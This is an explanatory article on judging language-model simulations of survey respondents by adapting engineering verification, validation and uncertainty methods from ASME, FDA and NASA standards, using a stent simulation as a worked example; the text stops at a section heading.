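# Validating Language-Model Simulations of Human Respondents with Engineering Verification and Validation Methods

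## What is a simulated respondent, and what is it used for?

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer questions as a person would. The researcher writes a short description of a person, called a persona, adds a survey question, and records the model's answer as if a person had given it. Many researchers call a set of these respondents a silicon sample. Political scientists, marketing departments and AI developers now use silicon samples where they would once have recruited people. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists ten firms that sell customer research of this kind, from start-ups such as Synthetic Users to the long-established polling company Ipsos.

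### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but "bananas" is more likely after "Can you eat". Persona prompting uses the same effect by placing a description of a person before the answer, which changes the probabilities of the possible answers.

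A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the program draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Near 0, it nearly always picks the most likely token. If the model gives "yes" 51% and "no" 49%, nearly all of a thousand simulated respondents with the same persona would then answer "yes".

Developers train most current models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text written by many people. In assistant training, developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to make the responses that raters prefer more probable. Well-known chatbots have gone through both stages.

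Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that assistant training spoils a model for simulating people because it concentrates probability on one polite and helpful voice, whereas a pretrained model contains a "mixture of voices". Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly argue that a model trained to avoid prejudice may be worse at simulating prejudiced people. Prompting an assistant model is still the usual practice, and it is not clear that this is always a mistake. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used Anthropic's assistant model Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version of their study. They found that fuller information about each person removed a good part of the distortion, so the contents of the prompt matter as well as the kind of model.

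### One simulated interview

One of Argyle and colleagues' studies, run as a mock interview, illustrates the whole procedure. They used the 2016 wave of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, and GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. For each real respondent, they wrote a transcript in which an interviewer asks a question, lists the permitted answers, and receives the answer that the respondent had given in the ANES.

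In their printed example, the respondent is a 29-year-old white man with a high school education. The American flag makes him feel "extremely good". He discusses politics with family and friends, is somewhat interested in it, calls himself a strong Republican, and voted for Donald Trump in 2016. The transcript ends by asking whether he ever attends religious services, with "yes" and "no" as the options, and GPT-3 continues from there. It generated "yes", though another sample from the same prompt might have been "no".

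A small program then matched the output to one of the permitted answers and recorded it as a number, as a survey company would. If nothing matched, it recorded a missing answer. For each of 4,270 ANES respondents, the researchers left out twelve items, one at a time, for the model to fill in, which took more than 50,000 prompts. The resulting table had the same layout as the original survey.

Why take the personas from real survey respondents? GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the electorate. Let V be a vote and B a background. The share of people voting a given way is a sum over backgrounds:

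P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

Without correction, the model supplies both P(V | B), the chance of a vote given a background, and P(B), the mix of backgrounds. In what they called silicon sampling, Argyle and colleagues kept the model's P(V | B) but replaced its P(B) with the mix of backgrounds in the ANES. This corrects who is in the sample but not errors in P(V | B). If the model is wrong about how young Republicans without a degree vote, simulating the right number of them will not correct that error.

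Prompts have grown longer since then, but they work the same way. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), the prompt opens with a profile of the person, tells the model to respond as that persona, and presents all the questions at once with instructions to give a machine-readable reply. If the program cannot read the reply, it queries the model again, up to ten times.

### The origin of silicon samples

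Argyle and colleagues, political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, posted their paper in September 2022, and *Political Analysis* published it in 2023. They proposed that GPT-3 contained many biases, each belonging to some group of people, and that the right persona could elicit the matching one. Most discussion of AI bias at the time treated it as a single defect of a model. They named the property algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups.

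They set four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's texts from human ones, and should be able to infer the persona's background from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt, and the associations between attitudes, demographics and behavior should match those in human data. They deliberately set no numerical thresholds and instead asked for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. Besides the mock interviews, they used GPT-3 to list four words describing each party's supporters and to predict votes in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections.

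Within US politics, they wrote, researchers could "confidently" use a GPT-3 silicon sample to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects, and such models were usable even without human data. But they did not claim to simulate any specific individual, and they held that researchers must first establish fidelity for the topic and groups in question. These positions are hard to reconcile, because establishing fidelity requires human data and the model is most useful where there are none. Using it there depends on how far a good match on one topic or group carries over to another. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), a re-examination of the mock-interview study, also found that the match with human data depended heavily on which simulation settings the researcher chose.

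### Demographic personas, digital twins and fine-tuned models

Simulated respondents differ mainly in how much the model receives about real people, and in what form.

The simplest kind of simulated respondent is the demographic persona, which requires only a table of the population's characteristics. It can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man", an example that Anthis and colleagues quote. Some researchers add invented detail. Kang, for example, has a pretrained model write whole life stories in response to open prompts such as "Tell me about yourself", and then matches the stories to the demographic profile of the population under study.

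A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from extensive data about one real person to answer new questions as that person would. Toubia and colleagues surveyed 2,058 US adults in four waves in early 2025, for about 2.4 hours each, on personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, among other topics. They converted each person's answers to plain text to serve as the persona, but withheld the answers to a set of behavioral experiments and a pricing study so that they could test the twin on them. Park and colleagues used an automated voice system to interview 1,052 US adults on their life stories and opinions for about two hours each, and put the transcripts, which averaged about 6,500 words, into the prompt. Even this much material leaves out most of a person, so *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation". It also notes that market research firms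 already hold panel data with hundreds of answers per person, so a company may be able to build twins without interviewing anybody.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on real people's answers, so that its answer probabilities move closer to theirs. Centaur was fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments, and SubPOP used survey data to train models to predict how opinions are distributed within subgroups. *Can Finetuning LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) used as few as 30 people, about the size of a pilot study, to try to make simulated answers more useful for pretesting surveys. Fine-tuning can also be combined with rich personas. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on some participants' interviews and answers, then tested it on other participants. Unlike a prompted persona, their model had been trained on human answers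 to the same questions it was predicting, so a comparison between the two should account for this.

### What people use them for

The boldest use of simulated respondents in survey research is to replace the poll. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, report a test of synthetic surveys made up of digital twins and reach an unfavorable verdict. A more cautious use is to test question wordings on simulated respondents, then use the better version in a survey of people.

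A second use is testing messages and policies before they are released. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), an August podcast episode, discusses the prospect of focus groups made up of hundreds or thousands of synthetic voters, varied by age, region and religion. An election campaign could show each of them two drafts of an advertisement and keep the one that did better. One of the guests, Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, has studied when political parties can justifiably use synthetic focus groups. Anthis and colleagues hope that governments might pilot large policy changes in a similar way.

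Companies also want to know what people would like or buy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, developed with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes a reply in its own words instead of picking a number on a purchase-intent scale. A program then measures how similar the reply is to a reference statement for each point on the scale, and uses these similarities to assign each point a probability. The developers compared the output with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products. The pricing study by Toubia and colleagues has a similar purpose. Participants decided whether to buy each of 40 products at a randomly chosen price, and the share who bought at each price gives a demand curve that the twins should reproduce.

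The remaining use is in building AI systems. Developers need to know how an assistant copes with a whole conversation, and recruiting people to talk to every new version is slow, so a second model plays the user. To test how well models do this, Kang had them write the user's side of 128 conversations from MultiWOZ, a collection in which people seek help with tasks such as booking a hotel. Kang then compared the models' turns with what the real users had written. Some developers also train assistants on the reactions of simulated users, so a poor imitation both produces wrong measurements and teaches the assistant to please simulated users rather than real ones.

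Simulated respondents are attractive mostly because they save money and time. Argyle and colleagues paid $75 to simulate 15,626 voters. Kang puts the cost of human participants on commercial platforms at $18 to $61 an hour, and the cost of a simulated persona at about two cents. Simulated answers arrive almost at once, whereas Toubia and colleagues needed about five weeks to collect answers from people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that researchers also hope simulated respondents will not tire of long questionnaires and might stand in for political elites, small minorities, or people in the past.

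Two of these advantages, lower cost and access to hard-to-reach groups, are weaker than they look. Building digital twins requires interviewing the people they are modeled on, which brings back much of the cost. Toubia and colleagues paid $37 to each person who finished all four waves, about $76,000 in total, and the expense makes sense mainly if many later studies reuse the data. Simulations of hard-to-reach groups are hard to check because real members are hard to find.

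### Population, estimand and error

Judging a silicon sample requires a few statistical terms. The population is the whole group that a study is about, such as all US adults. The estimand is the exact quantity researchers want to know about that group. It might be the share who support a tax, or a treatment effect, such as the difference in support between people who read message A and people who read message B. Researchers almost never observe the estimand directly, so they compute an estimate from a sample.

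Sampling error is the part of the gap between estimate and estimand that arises from chance in who was sampled. If 52% of a random sample of 1,000 adults support the tax, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 49% to 55%. Across many repeats of the poll, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true share.

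Sampling error hardly matters with simulated respondents, because one can always generate more of them. Suppose the true share is 52%, but the model's answers average 60%. A sample of 100,000 simulated respondents gives a confidence interval of roughly 59.7% to 60.3%, which misses the true share by more than seven points. The interval estimates the average of the model's answers, not the share among people, so generating more respondents won't close the gap.

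Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Studies of silicon samples often report it, but a high correlation doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. If real support for three policies is 40%, 50% and 60%, and simulated support is 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is 1 although every estimate is 20 points too low. These estimates rank the policies correctly, but they would mislead a candidate who wants to know whether a policy has majority support, because the third policy's real 60% appears as 40%. If the model underestimates support by the same amount for message A and message B, the errors cancel and the estimated treatment effect is correct.

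Whether a simulation is good enough depends on the estimand and on the decision the results will inform. Engineers who simulate bridges and aircraft have to settle this before anyone relies on their work, and they do so through verification and validation. Users of simulated respondents likewise need to know when and for what purposes they can rely on the answers, and how to check this.

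## How do engineers decide that a simulation can be trusted?

Engineers judge a simulation for one use at a time. They check that the software solves its equations accurately, compare its output with measurements of the real object, and estimate how far the output could still be from the truth. Then they decide whether the simulation is accurate enough for that use. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), calls the first three activities verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. ASME, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and NASA have published procedures based on them.

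One example is the simulation of a stent, a small mesh tube that a physician places in a narrowed artery to hold it open. Bernini, Hellmuth and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents*, simulated a commercial leg-artery stent made of an alloy that springs back after large deformations. They used a finite element program, which divides the metal into small blocks called elements and approximates the equations of motion for each block in short time steps.

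They used the model to predict the force the stent exerts when a test rig squeezes it, the shape of the stent and artery after the stent opens inside the vessel, and fatigue, meaning whether the metal will eventually crack under the pulse.

### Verification: does the program solve its equations correctly?

Verification is a question about mathematics and software, so it needs no measurements of a real stent. It has two parts.

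In code verification, engineers run the program on textbook problems with known exact solutions and check that the error shrinks as quickly as theory predicts when the elements get smaller. With a second-order method, halving the element size should cut the error to about a quarter, and a smaller reduction suggests a bug. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, rate this convergence check as the most stringent form of code verification. Bernini and colleagues relied on the software vendor's documentation for code verification, as most stent researchers do.

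Calculation verification applies to the problem the engineer wants to solve, which has no known exact answer. The engineer makes the elements and time steps smaller and checks whether the result settles. Bernini and colleagues did this with four meshes, from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 elements across each strut of the stent. The fatigue safety factor in the last column is the alternating strain the alloy can survive for ten million cycles, 0.4%, divided by the strain the model predicts, so a value below 1 means failure.

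| Elements across a strut | Outward force, compared with finest mesh | Predicted alternating strain | Fatigue safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | −13.8% | 0.008% | about 50 |
| 4 × 4 | +0.3% | 0.003% | about 130 |
| 6 × 6 | −0.1% | 0.016% | about 25 |
| 8 × 8 | reference | 0.020% | about 20 |

For the outward force, a 4 × 4 mesh is as good as the finest one and takes a fifth of the computing time. For fatigue, the same mesh overstates the safety factor more than sixfold. The safety factors from the two finest meshes still differ by a quarter, so the fatigue result may not have settled. The length of the time step had an even larger effect, changing the safety factor 14-fold. Yet the simulation met the check that most stent researchers use, that kinetic energy stays below 5% of internal energy, for most of the run. A model can evidently pass verification for one output and fail it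 for another, and a customary check may not detect the failure.

### Calibration, and why the same data cannot validate a model

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits measurements. The standard equations for nickel-titanium have up to 15 parameters, and few manufacturers publish values for them. In earlier work, Bernini and colleagues therefore tuned the parameters to match the force the real stent exerted when squeezed. They also pulled on rings of silicone tubing to measure the stiffness of their artificial artery.

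Validation means comparing the model's output with measurements that were not used to build or tune it. Bernini and colleagues opened real stents inside silicone tubes, in water at body temperature, and measured how far the tubes widened. They did the same in 3D-printed copies of two patients' arteries.

A made-up example shows why the two sets of data must be separate. Suppose a stent pushes back with 0.16 newtons when squeezed by 1 mm and with 0.20 newtons when squeezed by 2 mm. The force barely rises because the alloy deforms at a nearly constant load. An engineer who doesn't know this models the stent as a simple spring, with force F = kx, and sets the stiffness k to 0.16 newtons per mm, which matches the first measurement exactly.

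This match is not evidence for the spring model, because the engineer chose k to produce it. Any model with an adjustable stiffness would match the first measurement equally well, however wrong it was. The second measurement does test the model, which fails by predicting 0.32 newtons, 60% too high. A more flexible model would have the same problem, because a curve with two free parameters would pass through both points and only a third measurement could expose its errors.

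Calibration data are still worth reporting. In the FDA's scheme, a good fit after tuning can support a model, though usually as a complement to validation. A bad fit is also useful evidence, because a model that cannot match the data even after tuning must be missing something.

### How much error could a validation test miss?

When Bernini and colleagues opened the stent in a straight silicone tube, the tube's outer diameter came to 7.59 mm on average. The simulated diameter was 7.60 mm. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured one:

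E = S − D = 7.60 − 7.59 = 0.01 mm

It would be a mistake to conclude that the model is accurate to a hundredth of a millimeter. Both numbers contain errors, and these may have cancelled. The simulation's error has three parts: a modeling error from wrong or simplified equations, a numerical error from the finite mesh and time steps, and an input error from imprecise dimensions and material properties. The measurement has an error of its own. The true diameter drops out when one number is subtracted from the other, which leaves:

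E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D

The engineer wants to know δ_model, since the other errors are matters of computing time and measurement. Nobody knows the exact values of those other errors, but one can estimate their typical sizes, called standard uncertainties and written u. If the errors are independent, their typical combined size is the validation uncertainty, which ASME's 2009 standard for fluid dynamics and heat transfer, V&V 20, defines as:

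u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The modeling error then probably lies within about two validation uncertainties of E, or E ± 2u_val.

If we use the spread of the stent's measured diameters, 0.06 mm, as u_D, and assume a numerical uncertainty of 0.02 mm and an input uncertainty of 0.03 mm, then u_val = √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.07 mm, and the modeling error lies between −0.13 and +0.15 mm. The test supports the model if a physician needs the diameter to within 0.2 mm, but it is inconclusive if the physician needs it to within 0.05 mm, even though the observed difference was only 0.01 mm.

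The formula also shows which uncertainty is most useful to reduce. Eliminating the numerical uncertainty would only reduce u_val from 0.070 to 0.067 mm, whereas cutting the measurement uncertainty to 0.02 mm would reduce it to 0.041 mm. A sloppy experiment has a large u_D, so almost any simulation will agree with it "within uncertainty". Agreement therefore means little unless u_val is small compared with the accuracy that the decision requires.

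Percentage errors can also mislead. Bernini and colleagues report a largest error of about 1% of the diameter, or about 0.08 mm. The tube was already 7.2 mm wide before the stent went in, and the stent widened it by 0.39 mm, so a model that predicted no effect would have been only about 5% off. The largest error is about a fifth of the widening. Which percentage matters depends on whether the decision is about the diameter or the change in it.

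Uncertainty quantification means finding these u values and calculating how they affect the output. Engineers usually vary each input within its plausible range and rerun the simulation. Bernini and colleagues raised and lowered the dimensions and material properties by 10%. Changing the strut width by 10% altered the outward force by 17% to 25%, more than changing any of the six material properties did. In this case, an engineer with a limited budget should measure the struts more carefully before testing the alloy again.

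### Model discrepancy

Validation tells the engineer how wrong a model is at the points tested, but engineers often want predictions for other points. Kennedy and O'Hagan, two statisticians, proposed an influential way to handle this in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They split each observation into three parts. In a slightly simplified form, which leaves out a scaling constant, the equation is:

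y(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x is the test condition, such as how far the rig squeezes the stent. The model's output is η(x, θ), where θ stands for the parameters the engineer tunes, and ε is random measurement noise. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the systematic gap between the model and reality that remains even with the best possible parameters and any amount of computing. It may change with the test condition.

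This is difficult because the measurements alone can't show how much of the misfit comes from a wrong parameter and how much from a wrong equation. In the spring example, if we ignore the noise and keep k = 0.16, the discrepancy is 0 at 1 mm and −0.12 newtons at 2 mm. If k is 0.10 instead, the model predicts 0.10 and 0.20 newtons, and the discrepancy is +0.06 newtons at 1 mm and 0 at 2 mm. With its discrepancy added, each version matches both measurements exactly. To choose between them, the engineer needs outside knowledge, such as a separate stiffness measurement on a strip of the metal.

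Nobody has measured the discrepancy at 3 mm either, so it has to be estimated. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the discrepancy as an unknown smooth function whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a spring, but if the alloy suddenly stiffens at 2.5 mm, the estimate will be wrong and its stated uncertainty too small.

In Bernini and colleagues' results, the error changed with the conditions. In the straight tube, the predicted diameter was never off by more than about 1%. In the copies of patients' arteries, which bend and vary in width, the error reached 6.5%, and the error in the narrowest cross-section reached 17%. In one case the model predicted a gap of 1.74 mm between the stent and the artery wall when the actual gap was 3.09 mm. But it correctly predicted whether there was a significant gap in five of the six cases, which may be all a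 physician needs to know to choose a stent size.

### How much evidence is enough?

Every simulation has some error, so engineers need to decide how much checking each use requires. ASME's 2018 standard for medical devices, V&V 40, calls for more evidence when a wrong answer could cause more harm. The FDA adopted and extended this approach in its November 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. The guidance covers models built on physical or mechanistic laws but not purely statistical or machine-learning models. Pathmanathan (2024), an FDA scientist, presented the guidance's nine steps in a webinar of the same title, using the fatigue of a metal implant as the example.

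Engineers first state the question of interest, which must be about the device, not the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. Pathmanathan instead asks whether the device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to undergo.

The second step is to state the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will contribute to the answer. The manufacturer describes the type of model, its main inputs and outputs, and any other evidence that will help answer the question. For the stent, the manufacturer might combine simulated strains with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor.

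Third, the manufacturer assesses model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much weight the simulation carries relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. A fractured stent can injure the patient, so the consequence is high. The influence is moderate if there are also physical fatigue tests, and high if the simulation is the only evidence. An excellent model and a poor one get the same risk rating if they are used for the same purpose.

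In steps four to six, the manufacturer chooses which kinds of evidence to collect, sets a target level of rigor for each, and writes down why the planned evidence should be enough. ASME's standard implicitly assumes that validation means controlled bench tests, but these are impractical for many devices. The FDA therefore lists eight kinds of evidence, which also include comparison with animal or clinical data. One kind is population-based validation, in which the manufacturer compares the whole simulated group with data on a real population, without checking individual simulated patients.

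To set the targets, the manufacturer grades possible activities by rigor. For the number of test samples, the grades might be one, several, and a statistically meaningful number. A medium model risk would justify the middle grade. Bernini and colleagues tested two stents in the straight tube, which would meet a medium target but not a high one. The manufacturer can then show the plan to the FDA before spending money on it.

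In step seven, the manufacturer carries out the plan. Step eight is the adequacy decision, a judgment of whether the evidence obtained supports this use of the model at this level of risk. Step nine is a report on the model's credibility, separate from the report of the simulation's results.

ASME's standard divides credibility into thirteen factors, which Bernini and colleagues list. The right-hand column applies them to the stent.

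| Activity | Credibility factor | What it means for the stent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Software quality assurance | The program works correctly on the computer in use |
| | Numerical code verification | The program reproduces known exact solutions |
| | Discretization error | A finer mesh or shorter time step barely changes the result |
| | Numerical solver error | The solver's settings do not distort the result |
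| | Use error | The analyst entered the intended inputs |
| Validation | Model form | The equations and simplifications suit the alloy and the artery |
| | Model inputs | Strut dimensions and material properties are well known |
| | Test samples | Enough stents, measured well enough |
| | Test conditions | A sufficient range of vessels, under controlled conditions |
| | Equivalency of input parameters | Simulation and experiment use the same sizes and loads |
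| | Output comparison | The right outputs agree closely enough |
| Applicability | Relevance of the quantities of interest | The test measured the quantity that the decision depends on |
| | Relevance of the validation activities to the context of use | The test resembled the situation in which people will rely on the model |

The last two factors are easy to neglect, because a model can do well on the other eleven and still have been tested on the wrong thing. Bernini and colleagues validated the diameter of the widened vessel but not the fatigue prediction. Their good diameter result lends little support to a claim about fracture, which depends on tiny strains at particular points in the metal. They also tested the stent in silicone or resin tubes, although it is meant for diseased arteries. Viceconti and colleagues describe applicability as a matter of distance, with validation tests justifying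 more confidence the closer their conditions and measured quantities are to those of the intended use.

The same model can therefore need different evidence for different uses. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* studies the metal plates that surgeons use to fix broken ribs, and defines two contexts of use for its model. The first is checking whether a modification, such as a different number of holes, weakens an existing plate. The second is predicting the strength of new, pre-curved shapes, which takes the model further from its test data.

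Engineers may judge a simulation adequate for only some uses. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* concludes that its wear model is credible for uses of low to medium risk, and only when the test is run in one particular way. The FDA also recommends considering how far the predictions lie from the threshold that matters. Every setting that Bernini and colleagues tried gave a fatigue safety factor of about 20 or more, against a failure threshold of 1. A several-fold numerical error would not change the prediction of whether the device will crack under this load, but it would make it impossible to say which of two similar designs lasts longer. Even the prediction about cracking rests on a fatigue model that nobody has checked against physical tests, and on loads that include the pulse but not the bending of a leg.

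The procedure does not produce a credibility score. In the FDA's 2024 webinar, a manufacturer's employee asked how to set goals for a risk between two levels. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser, replied that the standard gives no number for the final credibility and that much depends on a somewhat subjective justification. Another participant hoped to get a device in the highest risk class approved on simulations alone. An FDA reviewer thought this was possible in theory but very challenging in practice, because model influence would be at its maximum.

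### NASA's standard

NASA's rules for simulation go back to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam struck the wing during launch, and while the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage with a program called Crater. This was a failure of applicability, because the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate Crater. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

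The accident investigators recommended that NASA develop and validate better models of debris damage. A follow-up report in 2004 broadened this into a call for an agency-wide standard. *The NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Zang, 2010) reports that five of NASA's ten centers opposed the draft in 2008, objecting to the paperwork and to having any rating scale, among other things. The chief engineer insisted on the scale, and NASA issued the standard that July without making it mandatory.

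NASA's current *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009B, was approved in March 2024. Like ASME's standard, it starts from a simulation's influence on a decision and the decision's possible consequences. A five-by-five matrix shows which combinations of the two make a project a clear candidate for full compliance, for example when a simulation is the only evidence for a decision that could do major damage to a spacecraft.

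The project then rates the simulation from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern the model's development, including the quality of its data, verification and validation. Six concern a particular use of the model, including the quality of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, and how well the analysts know which inputs most affect the results. There is no partial credit, and NASA warns against combining the ratings into one number. The levels for validation are as follows.

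| Level | What validation requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | A clear problem statement and a sound conceptual model that addresses it |
| 2 | Favorable comparison with a similar system, for at least some important outputs, at points within the real system's operating range |
| 3 | Favorable comparison with the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs, across a significant part of its operating range |
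| 4 | Favorable comparison with the real system in its actual operating environment, for all outputs, across its whole operating range |

A more detailed simulation may replace physical measurements if it has reached the same level itself. The stent model would probably score a 2 for its diameter predictions, since a silicone tube is a similar system to an artery. For fatigue, it could score no higher than 1. The project defines in advance what counts as a favorable comparison, and NASA's minimum is that the uncertainty ranges of simulation and measurement overlap. This requirement is weak on its own because wide ranges overlap easily.

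NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own thresholds and must report any shortfall. When analysts present results to decision makers, they have to give:

- the best estimate;
- the uncertainty, as a number or a description, or else a clear statement that no estimate is available;
- the ratings on all eleven factors, next to the thresholds;
- explicit warnings about broken assumptions, unmet criteria, or use beyond the model's limits;
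- the risks of relying on the results, and the qualifications of the people who produced them.

NASA also recommends including dissenting technical opinions. If analysts use a model outside the range in which it passed its tests, they must attach a warning stating how far outside they went and how that might affect the results. With such a warning, readers of the Crater analysis would have known how far the foam lay outside the test data.

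### Does a good rating mean that the predictions are reliable?

Szabó, an engineer who has written a textbook on the finite element method, argues that treating compliance with the ASME and NASA standards as proof that a simulation can be trusted creates an illusion of trustworthiness. He distinguishes credibility, which in these standards depends on whether people carried out the right activities, from reliability, which depends on how accurate the predictions are. A manager who needs to know every safety margin on a spacecraft to within 3% cannot get that from a chart of ratings between 0 and 4. A model could comply fully with both standards and still have no error estimate for the quantity that matters.

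Szabó would have engineers estimate the numerical error in each quantity of interest, and trust a model only within its domain of calibration, the range of conditions that its assumptions and data cover. His logical point holds despite his commercial interest. His company sells finite element software, and his article faults older programs of this kind and calls for customers to demand proof of reliability from vendors.

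NASA concedes in its 2008 standard, as quoted by Zang, that its credibility scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale rates the results, and the rigor of the work behind them, on factors that affect how far people should believe the results. The 2024 version likewise states that credibility cannot "be assessed directly". The premise is that more rigorous work generally makes results more believable, other things being equal. That is plausible, but the ratings don't measure how large the error is.

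Still, Szabó somewhat understates what the standards require. NASA makes analysts report uncertainty, and a rating of 3 or 4 for uncertainty requires numerical estimates for most outputs. The weakness is that analysts can meet the reporting requirement by stating that no estimate exists. Zang found engineers very reluctant to do this, but a project that did would still comply. Staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made a similar complaint to Szabó's and preferred to review the numerical results themselves.

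Szabó's approach has limits too. His spacecraft example works because engineers know the equations well and mainly have to control the numerical error. In another of his examples, a commander must decide whether a damaged helicopter can fly 250 miles to a repair shop. Nobody has flown the helicopter in that condition, so any estimate of its chance of failure has to rest on tests of other damage. In such cases, the commander needs both an error estimate from those tests and a judgment about whether it applies to this helicopter, which is the kind of judgment the applicability factors call for.

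## Can methods built for physical simulations be applied to a language model?

Methods built for physical simulations apply only in part to a language model. The steps that concern the decision are stating the question, defining the context of use, judging the model risk, and comparing the output with independent measurements, and these apply to a silicon sample with little change. Steps that deal with the equations mostly do not apply, because nobody has written down equations for how a person answers a survey.

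### The engineering notions and their counterparts

| Engineering notion | In the stent simulation | In a simulated survey |
|---|---|---|
| Governing equations | Laws of motion and a law for the alloy | The network's next-token probabilities, plus the assumption that they match people's answers |
| Numerical error | Error from finite elements and time steps | Chance variation from drawing a finite number of answers |
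| Inputs | Strut dimensions, material properties, loads | Personas, question wording, order of options, temperature |
| Test specimen | The stents opened on the bench | The people who supply the human reference data |
| Validation experiment | Opening stents in tubes and measuring the width | Putting the same question to a sample of the population |
| Domain of use | A range of vessel sizes and loads | A set of topics, populations, question formats and dates |

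The governing equations differ most. An engineer's equations describe the stent itself, whereas a language model's arithmetic describes text. A silicon sample therefore needs a further assumption:

P_model(answer | persona, question) ≈ P_people(answer | persona, question)

The laws of motion also apply to stents that nobody has built yet, so an engineer has some reason to expect a validated model to work for a slightly different design. No theory of how respondents behave supports the survey assumption in this way. The assumption might hold for questions about party loyalty and fail for questions about a new tax, and the researcher could not detect the failure from the model's calculations.

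Numerical error is easier to control in a simulated survey than in a simulation of a stent. Chance variation shrinks as the number of answers grows, and if the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can read off the probability of each option without sampling. For code verification, a researcher can replace the language model with a short program that answers "yes" 70% of the time and check that the rest of the software reports about 70%. If it reports 64% over many thousands of answers, the software is losing or misreading some of them.

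The wording of a prompt is better treated as an input to the simulation than as the equivalent of a mesh. Refining a mesh brings the result closer to the exact solution of the equations, but no series of rewordings converges on a correct prompt. The comparison with a physical input is also loose, because a strut has a true width that a microscope can measure, while "a strong Republican" and "someone who strongly supports the Republican Party" describe the same person equally well.

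People also vary more than engineered test specimens such as stents from one production line, which are nearly identical. Two people who fit the same persona can hold opposite views, so a validation experiment needs hundreds or thousands of people. For many uses, the simulation has to reproduce the spread of their answers as well as the average.

For a physical simulation, researchers can measure how far the domain of use extends beyond the tested conditions. If the bench tests stopped at vessels 7 mm wide, an 8 mm vessel lies 1 mm outside the range. There is no comparable unit for how far a question about a carbon tax is from one about gun control, so researchers who simulate respondents with a language model have to argue topic by topic that their tests are relevant.

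### Parameters nobody fitted, and models that change

Engineers fit a stent model's parameters to tests on the stent's metal, but nobody fitted a language model's billions of parameters to the survey question being studied. Researchers who prompt a commercial model can change the prompt and a few settings but not the parameters. Fine-tuning on survey answers is something like calibration, but the individual parameters still have no meaning that researchers could check separately.

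This makes it hard to tell a badly configured simulation from one that cannot do the job, the distinction that model discrepancy is meant to capture. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026), in *Model Capacity Frontier*, propose a practical way to tell them apart. The modeler fixes the architecture (the simulation's mechanisms), gives each remaining setting a plausible range, then runs many combinations and records the best fit. If the error hardly changes across the ranges, or the best runs fall at their edges, more tuning probably won't help.

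Zhao and colleagues applied engineering validation methods to a simulation of about 12,300 people leaving a graduation ceremony, which they compared with video from two years. Adding a language model to decide when and where people walked improved the match on the direction of the crowd's movement. It worsened the match on how many people were in the filmed area and where they stood, until the researchers redesigned that part. The method requires a judgment about what counts as a setting, and Zhao and colleagues note that prompts could be classified either way. In a survey, it would be natural to vary them. If fifty defensible combinations of wording, persona format and temperature all produce support between 56% and 62%, and a very large human survey finds 52%, the gap is probably model discrepancy.

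Another difficulty is that a validation result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. An alloy obeys the same physical laws after a test as before it, but a company can update a commercial language model without notice or a change of name. The old result then applies to a model that is no longer in use. Researchers can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They still need to repeat the test from time to time, because public opinion changes while the stored model stays the same.

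### The comparison error for one survey question

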